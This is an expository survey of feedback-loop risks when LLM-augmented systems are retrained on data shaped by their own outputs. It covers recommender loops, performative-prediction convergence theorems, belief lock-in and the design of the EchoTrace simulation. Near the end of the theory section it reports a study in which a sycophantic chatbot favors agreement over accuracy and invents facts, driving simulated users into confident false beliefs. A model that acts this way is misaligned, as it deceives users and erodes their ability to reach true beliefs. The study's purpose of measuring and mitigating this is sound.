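# Long-Term Feedback-Loop Risks in Repeatedly Deployed Systems That Use Language Models

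## How repeated deployment turns a model's output into later training data

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. Companies now build LLMs into shops, search engines and chat assistants, and repeatedly update those products, often with data about how people used the last version. A feedback loop occurs when a model's outputs change the data from which it, or its successor, later learns. Some feedback loops do good, but they can also pass a small bias or an invented fact from one version to the next, and perhaps amplify it.

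Suppose an online grocer uses a language model to write a short note on each customer's tastes. One customer buys three jars of chili paste for a party, and the model writes that she "loves spicy food". The shop's page then fills up with spicy dishes. They look fine and she is in a hurry, so she orders two of them. When the shop trains the next version of the model on its purchase log, those two orders strengthen the evidence that she loves spicy food, even though her tastes have not changed.

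The food-delivery company DoorDash has built something close to this. *Profile Generation with LLMs* (Miao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that reads a consumer's order history and writes a profile, such as "prefers spicy Sichuan dishes, avoids dairy", which the company's recommendation software can use. In July 2025, using customers' responses to change the model was still partly a plan. If experiments showed that profiles naming particular cuisines drew more engagement, the engineers could rewrite the model's instructions to favor that style. They also planned to train the model further on profiles that human reviewers had approved.

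By May 2026 DoorDash had a related system live. *Offline LLMs, Online Personalization* (Ji, Saboo and colleagues, 2026) explains how a language model composes rows of products for each customer's store page from a record of that customer's past behavior. One DoorDash employee, who keeps two cats, used to see a generic "Best Sellers" row at a pet store and now sees "Cat Dry Food". DoorDash regenerates the rows at intervals, so a bag of cat food bought from one row can enter the customer's record and influence later rows. This can happen without any change to the model, because the record it reads has changed.

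### The deployment cycle

A deployment cycle is one round of releasing a model, collecting data from its use, and updating it on that data. It has four stages: output, user response, recorded data and update.

The model's output determines which items or answers people see, and how often. People then select some of that output through their responses. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that people are more likely to share a model's answer, or to use its code in their own project, when the answer works.

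A log records a customer's purchase but rarely the reason for it, and it cannot record what the customer would have bought from a different page. For chat assistants, the record is often the conversation itself. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that six US developers appear to train on their users' chats by default. Model output can also reach training data through the public web. Corrêa and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on web pages that by then included text its users had produced with GPT-3 and posted.

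Companies often want this feedback loop. In PYMNTS's *Etsy's 'Algotorial Curation' Blends Human Touch With AI Smarts*, an executive of the online marketplace Etsy said that "more engagement will fuel a more curated, personalized experience and vice versa." A cycle can take hours rather than months. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding assistant whose makers turn users' reactions into a training signal and produce a new version every five hours.

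The last link, the update, takes several forms. Retraining means updating a model on newly gathered data. A developer can restart each time from the same fixed model or continue from the latest version, but a model that is continued may retain the effects of earlier rounds even after someone has cleaned the data. Fine-tuning further trains an already capable model on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that its outputs come to resemble them. In preference training, people or a scoring program rate alternative answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

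Developers can also run preference training in rounds. In one experiment in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (2025), the researchers split 60,000 instructions into three parts, trained on one part at a time, and scored new answers from the updated model after each round. The model's score against a rival model's answers rose each time. Its answers also became significantly longer, which the researchers had not intended.

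Corrêa and colleagues prove that fine-tuning a model only on the answers people kept pushes it in the same direction as reinforcement learning, a method that trains by reward, with a reward of one for a kept answer and zero for a rejected one. Fine-tuning can therefore resemble preference training even when nobody has defined a reward or knows that one exists. The effect was benign in their experiment, where a checking program stood in for the users and kept only correct solutions to planning puzzles. After five rounds, a small model solved more than twice as many puzzles as at the start. The researchers warn that a biased checker's bias could build up over the rounds in the same way.

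### Where the language model sits

Much of the research on these loops concerns recommender systems, which select and rank items, such as films or products, for each user. A conventional recommender learns mostly from logs of who chose what. An LLM-augmented recommender adds a language model that produces data, user profiles, rankings or answers. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) surveys 116 studies of LLM-augmented recommenders from leading conferences and sorts the language model's work into five roles. Four of the studies date from 2023 and 39 from the first five months of 2026.

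An augmenter generates artificial interactions for the training data. In one system, the model reads a customer's history, compares two items that nobody in the training data has chosen, and picks the one it predicts the customer would prefer. That pick is added to the training data as an interaction before any customer has responded to it. A representer writes a profile of a user or an item, such as a list of liked and disliked film genres, which other software converts into numbers. The note about spicy food is an example of a representer's output.

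The other roles directly affect what the customer sees. A model in the recommender role reorders a list of candidates or writes out the titles of items to suggest, and a title it writes may not belong to any real item. An explainer gives reasons for a recommendation or a profile. An agent runs the whole process, sometimes as a team of models that divide up the analysis of users, the analysis of items, the search and the final decision. Designers often combine roles, so a mistaken profile from one model becomes the input of another. Park and colleagues examine the augmenter, representer and recommender in a simulation of repeated cycles, also called EchoTrace.

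### Five places where a decision can feed back

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) treats an automated decision as a chain: a person arrives, has certain real characteristics, shows some measurable features, receives a prediction and a decision, and produces an outcome that may enter the training data. The paper describes five types of feedback loop, which differ in which part of the chain the decision alters. It illustrates each type with a small simulation of a platform that decides whether to show one item to 1,000 users from two groups.

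A sampling loop changes who uses the system. For example, voice assistants have worked less well for non-native speakers. If those speakers stop using the product, its new training data comes from native speakers, and it may get even worse for non-native speakers. In the simulation, users who did not see the item left, and new users tended to resemble those who stayed. The less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89.

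An individual loop changes the person, as when a news feed shifts a reader's political opinions, while a feature loop changes only the measurements of the person. For example, a borrower who repays a loan gets a higher credit score, and a viewer's watch time depends on what the site showed them, whether or not their interests change. A feature loop can also correct errors. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, the system initially underestimated one group's interest in an item, and the error disappeared as new clicks came in.

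In the model loop, a system's decisions leave gaps in its later training data. A lender learns about repayment only from people who received loans, and a hiring program gets data on skills only from people the firm hired. In the simulated platform, predictions quickly became accurate for the group that saw the item often but stayed poor much longer for the other group. An outcome loop changes the result before anyone records it. For example, when a bank judges a borrower risky and charges a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely. When Pagan and colleagues let the recommendation itself raise or lower the chance of a click, the predictions settled about 0.2 away from users' real interest on a scale from 0 to 1, too high for one group and too low for the other.

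Several loops can run at once, and it may not be possible to tell them apart from the log. If the grocer's customer has acquired a taste for chili, her new orders accurately reflect her preferences (an individual loop), but if she only took what was at the top of the page, they are misleading (a feature or an outcome loop). The log contains the same two orders in both cases, but the shop has a reason to correct its profile of her only in the second.

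Feedback loops can also make a model appear more or less accurate than it is. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two hospital models. If one predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw treatment, and the patient's death then makes the prediction appear correct. If the other predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, follow-up care may keep the patient at home, and the useful warning then looks like a mistake in the record.

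### Persistence is not amplification

A harm that enters a loop can fade, as the measurement error did in the simulated feature loop, or persist at about the same level. It can also accumulate in the data, meaning that faulty records pile up whether or not the system treats the next person any worse. Or the loop can amplify it, meaning that over deployment cycles the measured harm grows beyond what a comparison without the loop shows. Writers on the subject often don't distinguish between these terms, and Park and colleagues use "persist", "accumulate" and "amplify" without defining how they differ.

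*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a dataset of photographs of women who work in healthcare. Two thirds are labeled "nurse" and one third "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two groups. A model that always chooses the most likely label will label every new picture "nurse", while a model that reproduces the proportions of its training data will label a random two thirds "nurse".

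In an invented example, the dataset starts with 300 correct labels, and in each cycle people add 150 more correct ones while the model adds 150 of its own. With the always-nurse model, the share of nurses in the dataset rises from 67% to 75%, then 78%, then 79%. Human labels alone would have kept it at 67%, so the loop has amplified the skew. With the proportional model, the share stays at 67%, so the skew persists but doesn't grow. But that model labels at random, so it gets about 67 of its 150 pictures wrong in every cycle, and the total number of wrong labels grows from about 67 to 133 to 200. Anyone who claims amplification therefore has to say which quantity grew.

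It also needs a comparison, which a rising curve does not supply. Say that the grocer tracks the percentage of orders that go to its ten best-selling products:

| | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop with the loop | 40 | 44 | 48 | 52 |
| No loop, steady tastes | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| No loop, tastes converging anyway | 40 | 44 | 48 | 52 |
| No loop, tastes converging faster | 40 | 46 | 52 | 58 |

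The shop observes only the top row. The other rows show what might have happened without the loop. If the second row is correct, the loop has added 12 points by the fourth cycle. If the third is correct, it has added nothing, and if the fourth is correct, it has kept concentration lower than it would have been. The loop can also have an effect when the shop's figure doesn't change. If that figure had stayed at 40 while the comparison fell to 28, the loop would have prevented concentration from falling without increasing it.

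Taori and Hashimoto can use the original human labels as their baseline because human labelling never changes in their set-up. A real shop's sales change with seasons, fashions and new competitors, so the baseline has to be a group of customers or a parallel simulation that differs only in lacking the loop. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such controlled studies from observational ones, which follow a single system and make it hard to establish causes. It adds that people influence one another, which is hard to eliminate on a live platform. If customers outside the loop start buying what customers inside it have made popular, the baseline includes part of the loop's effect, and the measured amplification is too small.

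### What a test before release leaves out

Developers usually score a new model once, on past data they set aside. No user has yet responded to this model, so three of the four links in the cycle are missing. Earlier versions may also have influenced the past data. For example, the note "loves spicy food" matches the customer's most recent orders well because the shop's page helped bring about those orders. Fybish and Susnjak cite work showing that the effects of a loop may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

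A live trial uses real responses, but its designers learn only about what they measure during the period they choose. Ji and colleagues report that their personalized rows raised the order rate for pet products by about 1% in a three-week experiment. The order rate does not measure whether a customer's page narrows over many refreshes.

Few studies test a system over several update cycles, even in research on recommender systems, the field that has studied feedback loops most. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) cites an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies evaluated their methods offline without updating the model. Its own review screened 347 papers for bias remedies tested through repeated updates, in simulation or with live users, and 24 qualified. The paper also points to simulations in which a remedy worked at first but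 failed after many rounds of retraining.

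## What mathematics predicts about repeated retraining

Since 2020, researchers have proved theorems about whether a model that a company keeps retraining eventually stops changing, and whether the version it settles on is any good. All of the proofs rely on simplifying assumptions about users, and much of the disagreement between the results comes from differences in those assumptions.

### Stable models and optimal models

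In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it forecasts, as the bank's estimate of a borrower's risk does in an outcome loop. They describe the whole loop with one function, D, where D(θ) is the data that would come in if the company deployed model θ. For the online grocer, D(θ) is the purchase log that version θ of its model would produce. The grocer doesn't know D and sees only the logs of versions it has released.

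Perdomo and colleagues describe retraining as repeated risk minimization, in which the company replaces its model in each deployment cycle with the one that has the lowest average error on the latest data. A stable point is a model that this procedure leaves unchanged, because it fits the data that results from its own deployment better than any other model would. An optimal point is a model whose error on the data from its own deployment is lower than any other model's error on the data from that other model's deployment. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a company can check stability with data from one deployment, but to check optimality it would have to know what data every other model would have led to.

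Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance of heads by a fifth of a point. The stable forecast is 75%, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is about 83%, even though the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast has a lower error because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. "Optimal" here means the lowest error for the forecaster. A grocer could achieve that by making its customers more predictable, which they may not want.

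### When retraining settles

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues relates the sensitivity of the data to the curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model moves. The loss is like a bowl with the best-fitting model at the bottom. When the data shift, the bottom moves a little if the bowl is steep and a lot if it is shallow. The steepness is γ, and β measures how strongly the slope of the bowl changes when the data change. If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ, so if that ratio is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold.

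Without such a condition, retraining may never settle, even in a very simple setting. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) notes that such jumps in the outcome are common in practice, because lenders and other decision-makers often act on whether a score passes a cutoff.

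If the data respond smoothly but strongly, stable points exist, but retraining may not find them. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) examines whether a better procedure could. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a proof that finding stable points is PPAD-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as finding equilibria in games, for which no fast general method is known. A company willing to use more than one model can avoid this difficulty. Farina and Perdomo show that a random mixture of past versions can be approximately stable even when the data respond with sudden jumps, if the company updates with an algorithm whose average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

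Convergence is also weak evidence that a model is good. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points lie close together when the loss is steep and doesn't react too sharply to the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs cases in which retraining converges to a unique stable point that has the *highest* error of any model, when each model is measured on the data its own deployment produces. This happens when ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, inside the range where the theorem guarantees convergence. In such a case, an engineer could see the updates get smaller every month while the model approached the worst available choice.

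Two simplifying assumptions limit these results. The basic theory assumes that D has no memory, so the world reacts to each model as if it were the first one ever deployed. This fails when a customer acquires a taste for chili, because the same page would produce different orders a year later. The main theorems also assume that the company learns from the whole population. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the company learns from a sample, such as the San Francisco users of a routing app that will later open to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the sample's reactions confirm the predictions while the wider population's reactions make them wrong. The paper's bounds on the error get looser as more people react, so a company can conclude less from its data the more it changes its users' behavior.

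### A signal that the model cannot change

Recommendations often strongly influence what people choose, a case the original theorem does not settle. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) addresses this case by adding the assumption that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. In Hardt's example, a site predicts how long visitors will watch a video. Watch time depends partly on the video's quality and partly on how prominently the site displays it, and that prominence depends on the prediction.

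Let the grocer predict how many jars of chili paste a customer will order per month. Customers would order *s* jars without any help from the page. The page gives more room to products that the model expects to sell, so each predicted jar brings in *b* extra jars. If the current prediction is *x*, average orders are *s* + *bx*. The grocer now fits a new prediction, *y*, by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty, δ*y*², on large predictions. Such a penalty is a form of regularization, which engineers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. Apart from a term that *y* cannot affect, the quantity to minimize is

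(*y* − *s* − *bx*)² + δ*y*²

Its slope is 2(*y* − *s* − *bx*) + 2δ*y*. Setting the slope to zero gives Hardt's update rule:

next prediction = (*s* + *b* × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

The prediction stops changing at *s*/(1 + δ − *b*). Each round multiplies the distance from that value by *b*/(1 + δ), so for positive feedback the process settles if *b* is smaller than 1 + δ. With no penalty (δ = 0), this becomes *b* < 1, which matches the condition of Perdomo and colleagues because γ/β equals 1 for squared error. A penalty increases the curvature of the loss, so the process can settle under stronger feedback.

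In the table, *s* is 0.2 throughout and the model starts from a prediction of zero.

| Feedback and penalty | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.5, δ = 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| *b* = 0.9, δ = 0 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1.30 | 1.76 | 2.0 |
| *b* = 1.1, δ = 0 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 3.19 | 11.45 | never |
| *b* = 1.1, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

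With *b* = 0.9 and no penalty, the prediction settles at 2.0 jars, ten times what customers would order unprompted. Customers who see that page do order 0.2 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.0 jars, so the prediction is perfectly accurate and no accuracy test on the shop's own data would reveal a problem.

With *b* = 1.1 and no penalty, predictions and orders grow without limit. Real customers would eventually run out of money or cupboard space, so the straight-line response must fail at some point, but the equation doesn't show where. (A stable point does exist, at minus 2 jars, but retraining moves away from it.) With a penalty of 0.5, the same shop's prediction settles at 0.5 jars. That prediction is permanently too low, since customers then order 0.75 jars, 50% more than predicted, and the loop still nearly quadruples their orders.

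Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback using three successive versions of the model. In the second row of the table, the prediction rises by 0.18 and then by 0.162, and the ratio of the second rise to the first is 0.9, which is *b*. Subtracting 0.9 × 0.20 from 0.38 then gives *s*. This would give the grocer an estimate of sales without the loop, which its log doesn't otherwise provide. But the method works only if *s* and *b* stay constant. Tastes drift, and when they do, the ratio mixes the drift with the feedback, so the shop still needs a control group.

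### Equal products with unequal feedback

The grocer might sell two products that customers like equally, rice and a sauce, each with *s* = 0.2. The rice has *b* = 0.5 and the sauce has *b* = 0.9, perhaps because the page has a large banner for sauces and none for rice. Without a penalty, their sales settle at 0.4 and 2.0. Retraining has converged and both predictions are accurate, but the sauce outsells the rice five to one for reasons unrelated to customers' tastes. A third product that customers like better, with *s* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.5, settles at 0.6 and ranks well below the sauce.

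This affects how far to trust Hardt's most encouraging conclusion, that repeated optimization will eventually settle on quality even if a click depends 90% on the display ranking and only 10% on the item's quality. When feedback is equally strong for every item, the ranking of the items is preserved, though the absolute numbers can be far off. Hardt also considers unequal feedback and notes that the result then may not match the stable signal.

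A penalty reduces the distortion. At δ = 2, the better-liked product settles at 0.12 and the favored sauce at about 0.095, so the order is right again, though every prediction is now only a third of actual orders. Hardt's other remedy is to rescale all the predictions after each round so that only their relative sizes matter. If feedback is uniform, this recovers the true ranking however strong the feedback is, though sometimes slowly. Halving the error (measured by an angle between the two rankings' scores) takes about seven rounds in the 90-to-10 case and about 69 in a 99-to-1 case. Rescaling doesn't correct the distortion between the two equal products. Hardt's theorem for more varied feedback requires the feedback to preserve the direction of the stable signal, and feedback values of 0.5 and 0.9 shift that direction toward the sauce.

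### Language models trained on mixed text

The same reasoning applies to a language model that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Suppose each round's training data combine real text with text from the latest model. Hardt assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so the new model reproduces the mixture exactly, and each round multiplies the model's distance from real text by the generated share of the data. If 90% of the data are generated, 35% of the original distance remains after ten rounds and 12% after twenty.

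The error can vanish even if the share of real text declines over time, as long as it doesn't decline too fast. Hardt proves that the error vanishes if the sum of the shares over all rounds grows without limit, or if any single round uses only real text. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite, and half of the original error remains.

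Developers often keep old data, which greatly slows the recovery. Suppose each round adds one part real text and nine parts generated text to a growing pool. The error still goes to zero, but after many rounds, halving it takes about a thousand times as many further rounds as have already passed. If the developer trained only on each round's new mixture, halving the error would take seven rounds.

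With no real text at all, Hardt's model stays as it is. This result depends on an idealization. Real models learn from finite samples that can miss rare words and facts, and experiments have found that models trained only on their own output can degrade. A less obvious assumption is that the "real" text is independent of the model. When someone writes up a chat assistant's answer in their own words, the text is human-written but provides no new evidence about whether the answer was right.

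### The lock-in theorem

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) includes this problem in its mathematical model. One language model and *N* − 1 users all estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every user takes a new measurement that is noisy but right on average. The users don't talk to one another. Each reports a belief and a degree of confidence to the model, which combines the reports and broadcasts the result. Users then combine the broadcast with their own measurements.

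The model multiplies each user's stated confidence by a trust factor, λ₁, and each user multiplies the model's stated confidence by another, λ₂. A factor of 1 leaves the stated confidence unchanged, and a factor of 0.1 reduces it to a tenth.

Everyone in this setup combines beliefs by adding up confidence, which is correct for independent sources, but these sources are not independent. Suppose a user reports that the number is about 10, and the model works this into its answer. The user takes that answer as separate support for 10 and reports 10 again with more confidence. The model counts the new report too and broadcasts the result to everyone else. One trip from the users to the model and back multiplies old confidence by λ₁ on the way in, adds it up over *N* − 1 users, and multiplies it by λ₂ on the way out, for an overall factor of (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

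If this factor is below 1, the echoes die away, new measurements prevail, and every user's belief converges on the truth. Qiu and colleagues prove that the same happens at exactly 1. Above 1, inherited confidence grows exponentially, while the confidence that the measurements justify grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. New evidence keeps arriving, but it counts for less and less, and beliefs freeze at a value that depends mostly on the errors in the early measurements. The probability that this value is the true one is zero. (The theorem as printed refers to users' private beliefs, which come from measurements alone and would converge on the truth anyway; the proof concerns the combined beliefs.)

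With *N* = 101, there are 100 users, and 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so lock-in follows if both trust values are even slightly above 0.1. At 0.2 each, the factor is 4, and ten trips around the loop multiply the original confidence by about a million. Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but note in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. This caveat is important. If the model gave each of the 100 users a weight of 1/100, averaging their confidence instead of adding it up, the factor would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require users to take the model's confidence at more than face value.

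In this theorem, "false" also means only "not exactly right", however small the error. A hundred users whose early mistakes mostly cancel out could lock in a belief that is very nearly true, but they would be far too sure of it and would hardly notice if the truth later changed.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge leaving out forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and abilities that a model acquires from sources other than people. For example, when a model learns arithmetic from a program that checks its answers, users' beliefs cannot affect that evidence. They also looked for signs of lock-in in a simulation and in chat logs, but the theorem does not depend on either.

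### Why one result reassures and the other alarms

The two theorems are consistent. Hardt's rule about adding up the shares of real text also holds for the lock-in model if "share" means the weight of users' own measurements in their combined beliefs. Below the threshold, this weight levels off at a constant. At the threshold, it shrinks roughly as 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of rounds. In both cases the sum of the weights grows without limit, so early errors disappear over time. Above the threshold, the weight shrinks exponentially, the sum is finite, and some of the early error remains permanently.

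The disagreement is about what happens to independent evidence in a real system. Hardt assumes that it keeps arriving fast enough and keeps its weight. This is plausible for a grocer, because customers still buy things they would have bought anyway and the log counts each purchase once. Qiu and colleagues assume that repetition makes people and models more confident, which is plausible for a chat assistant that learns from users who have taken its answers as confirmation. Neither paper estimates the weight of independent evidence in a deployed product.

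Hardt and Qiu and colleagues also apply different standards of success. The grocer whose sales forecast settled at ten times natural demand has a stable and possibly well-ordered model by Hardt's standard, whereas Qiu and colleagues count a population as having failed even if it settles only slightly away from the truth.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who average their neighbors' beliefs with the output of an AI system that trains on everyone's beliefs, so confidence never accumulates. But each person receives only one piece of evidence, at the start. Beliefs always converge, and the researchers compare the resulting error with the error the same population would reach without the AI. If the system updates slowly enough, some ways of weighting its training data reduce the error across a range of social networks and usage patterns,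 but if it updates too fast, essentially none do. In a population where the majority group is twice the size of the minority, an AI that gives the majority more than 80% of the training weight always leaves people further from the truth than no AI would. Fast updating does harm because the system copies beliefs that it has just influenced. By contrast, in Hardt's basic equation, retraining twice as often would only reach the same end point sooner.

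If double counting causes lock-in, a model that can recognize repeated information should resist it. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) reports a small test. The researchers trained language models to give less weight to reports derived from earlier ones, then tested them in a simulated feedback loop. Over three rounds, the models received an AI report and up to three human repetitions of it, with no new evidence. The researchers measured how far the models' beliefs drifted and two kinds of error in them. Average reductions across the three measures ranged from 65% to 77% for Qwen models and from 79% to 91% for Phi models. However, the simulated people followed a fixed formula, and three rounds are too few to test for lock-in.

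Warning users that a chatbot is sycophantic may not fully protect them from false beliefs. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and a user who weighs evidence perfectly by the rules of probability. The chatbot favored support for the user's last stated opinion over accuracy. It was not retrained, so the feedback loop ran within a single conversation. When the chatbot was always sycophantic and could invent facts, half of the users who were unaware of the sycophancy became at least 99% sure of something false within 100 exchanges. Telling users about the sycophancy and restricting the chatbot to true statements each lowered the rate. Even with both measures, some users still became confident in something false, because a chatbot can mislead by choosing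 which truths to mention.

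## How a controlled multi-stage simulation is built

The theorems on retraining depend on how much independent evidence a model keeps receiving when it learns from its own users. In a simulation, researchers can set that amount. Park and colleagues built EchoTrace, a replay simulation, to test LLM-augmented recommenders. It keeps the timing and volume of real people's logged activity but replaces some or all of the items they chose with the system's recommendations. No live users take part, so researchers can rerun the same months with a different system or a different share of recommended items.

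### From a real log to a simulated one

EchoTrace starts from a log in which each entry has a user, an item and a time. It uses all entries up to a cutoff time *t* as the first training set, *L*₀, and divides the time after *t* into *N* equal periods, each representing one deployment cycle.

Only users with entries on both sides of the cutoff take part. The system would have no history to use for someone who joined later, and the simulation would have no activity to replay for someone who left. But this requirement excludes newcomers, the users for whom a language model's output depends most on guesswork. A user counts as active in a period if the real log has at least one entry from her during that period.

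In each period, the system produces a ranked list for every active user. The simulation then injects the recommended items, adding them to the log as if the user had consumed them. The researchers retrain the system on the enlarged log, and the next period begins.

The list for user *u* has exactly *K*ᵤ items, the number the user actually consumed in that period. If everyone received ten items instead, a customer who buys one thing a month would count for as much as one who buys ten, and the simulated log would differ from the real one in volume as well as content. Because the numbers match, only the choice of items can explain a difference between the logs. However, this also means that recommendations can never make anyone buy more, buy less or leave, so the sampling loop that Pagan and colleagues describe, in which poorly served users quit, cannot occur in EchoTrace.

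The mixing coefficient, α, sets the share of injected items that come from the system. For each active user, the simulation injects

⌊α*K*ᵤ⌋ recommended items and *K*ᵤ − ⌊α*K*ᵤ⌋ real ones,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If *S*ₙ is the set of all these entries for period *n*, the training data grow by the rule

*L*ₙ = *L*ₙ₋₁ ∪ *S*ₙ

Suppose the grocer's customer actually bought rice, milk, apples and tofu in one period, so *K*ᵤ = 4. The system still classifies her as a lover of spicy food, so it ranks chili oil first, then hot sauce, kimchi and spicy noodles.

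| α | Items from the system | Items from the real log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | chili oil, hot sauce, kimchi, spicy noodles | none |
| 0.5 | chili oil, hot sauce | two of rice, milk, apples and tofu |
| 0 | none | rice, milk, apples, tofu |

At α = 1, the next version of the system learns from a customer who bought nothing but spicy food. At α = 0.5, half of the new evidence about her is real. (A study also has to specify how it picks the two real purchases that stay.)

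Rounding down makes the true share of recommended items smaller than α for people who consume little. At α = 0.5, a customer with three purchases gets one recommended item, or 33%, and a customer with one purchase gets none. Park and colleagues ran the simulation at α = 1 and α = 0.5, and describe α = 1 as a stress test, not a realistic deployment.

### The datasets and the systems

The three datasets cover films, books and local businesses. The film data come from MovieLens, a website where people rate films and receive recommendations. They contain about a million ratings of 3,693 films by 5,400 users between 2000 and 2003. Park and colleagues put the cutoff after the first 80% of the ratings and divided the rest into five periods. Only 1,143 users, about 21%, were active both before and after the cutoff. The book data come from Amazon and cover 2017, with 34,375 users and 25,882 books.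 For these, the cutoff comes halfway through the interactions and the second half is divided into five periods. 91% of users were active both before and after the cutoff.

These settings make the loop much weaker for films than for books, even at the same α. Each user receives as many items as she really consumed, so the injected items can't outnumber the real entries after the cutoff. By the end of a run at α = 1, they can make up at most a fifth of the film system's training data but up to half of the book system's. If a harm grows faster for books, the reason may be the larger share of injected items. Park and colleagues report that the trends held for other cutoffs and numbers of periods.

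The researchers tested one system for each of three roles. The augmenter follows *Large Language Models as Data Augmenters for Cold-Start Item Recommendation* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). It guesses which of two products a customer would prefer when nobody has bought either. Without these guesses, a conventional recommender would have nothing from which to learn about new products. In the paper's example, the augmenter chooses between a conditioner and a mascara for a customer who has bought several hair treatments. The recommender is then trained to score the chosen product above the other. In a test on Amazon beauty products, one recommender's top ten included the new product that a customer went on to buy 2.32% of the time with the guesses, compared with 0.22% without them.

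Wang and colleagues ask customers to choose between two products because asking about one random new product would usually get the answer "no" and give the recommender little information. A forced choice shows a preference even when the customer wants neither product.

The representer is the system from *LLMRec* (2023), in which a language model writes profiles and fills in missing item attributes. A recommender that learns from the network of users and items takes both as input.

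Park and colleagues use A-LLMRec as the recommender. *Large Language Models meet Collaborative Filtering* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced A-LLMRec, which combines a language model with a conventional recommender. A small network converts what the conventional recommender has learned about users and items into input for the language model. In EchoTrace, the language model writes out its recommendations instead of choosing from a list.

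| System | Language model | Estimated cost per cycle, films | Estimated cost per cycle, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmenter | GPT-4o (August 2024) | $15.60 | $27.45 |
| Representer | GPT-4o (August 2024) | $13.80 | $122.40 |
| Recommender (A-LLMRec) | OPT-6.7B | $0 | $0 |

The zero costs are for a free, downloadable model and exclude the cost of the computer. Both language models are old by late-2026 standards, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

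In all three designs, "retraining" doesn't train the language model on the simulated purchases. Kim and colleagues keep both the language model and the conventional recommender fixed and train only the network between them, though a company can swap in a newer recommender. The augmenter and the representer only prompt their language model. The feedback loop runs through the log, the histories that the language model reads and the smaller models around it, so EchoTrace doesn't test what happens when a language model trains on its own text.

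### Measuring at three points

Park and colleagues look for bias and fabrication in three phases. In the first, they examine what the language model generates, such as profiles and artificial preferences, before a recommender uses it. In the second, they examine the ranked lists in a single period. In the third, they track both over repeated cycles and check whether users or items are drifting apart.

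Measuring each phase separately helps locate a fault. Too many bestsellers in the grocer's final log could come from profiles that exaggerate common tastes, from a ranking model that favors familiar names, or from several cycles of accumulated purchases, and each cause would need a different fix. A mistake in one phase may also have no effect on the next. For example, a profile can give the wrong age for a customer whose recommendations don't depend on age.

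One fault can hide another. A system that invents products will seem to favor bestsellers less, because invented products have no sales. Someone who measured only popularity would count this as an improvement.

Finding faults in two phases doesn't show that one caused the other. If profiles and recommendation lists both lean toward bestsellers, the lists might have done so even with perfect profiles. To find out, researchers would have to run the same recommender with corrected profiles, or with none.

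### Four measures

The popularity gap compares what the system recommended to a user with what she really consumed:

popularity gap = average popularity of recommended items − average popularity of consumed items

An item's popularity is its number of interactions in the training data. If four recommended products have 900, 700, 500 and 300 past purchases, their average popularity is 600. If the four products the customer bought average 250, the gap is 350. A positive gap means the system recommends items that are more popular, on average, than the ones the customer bought.

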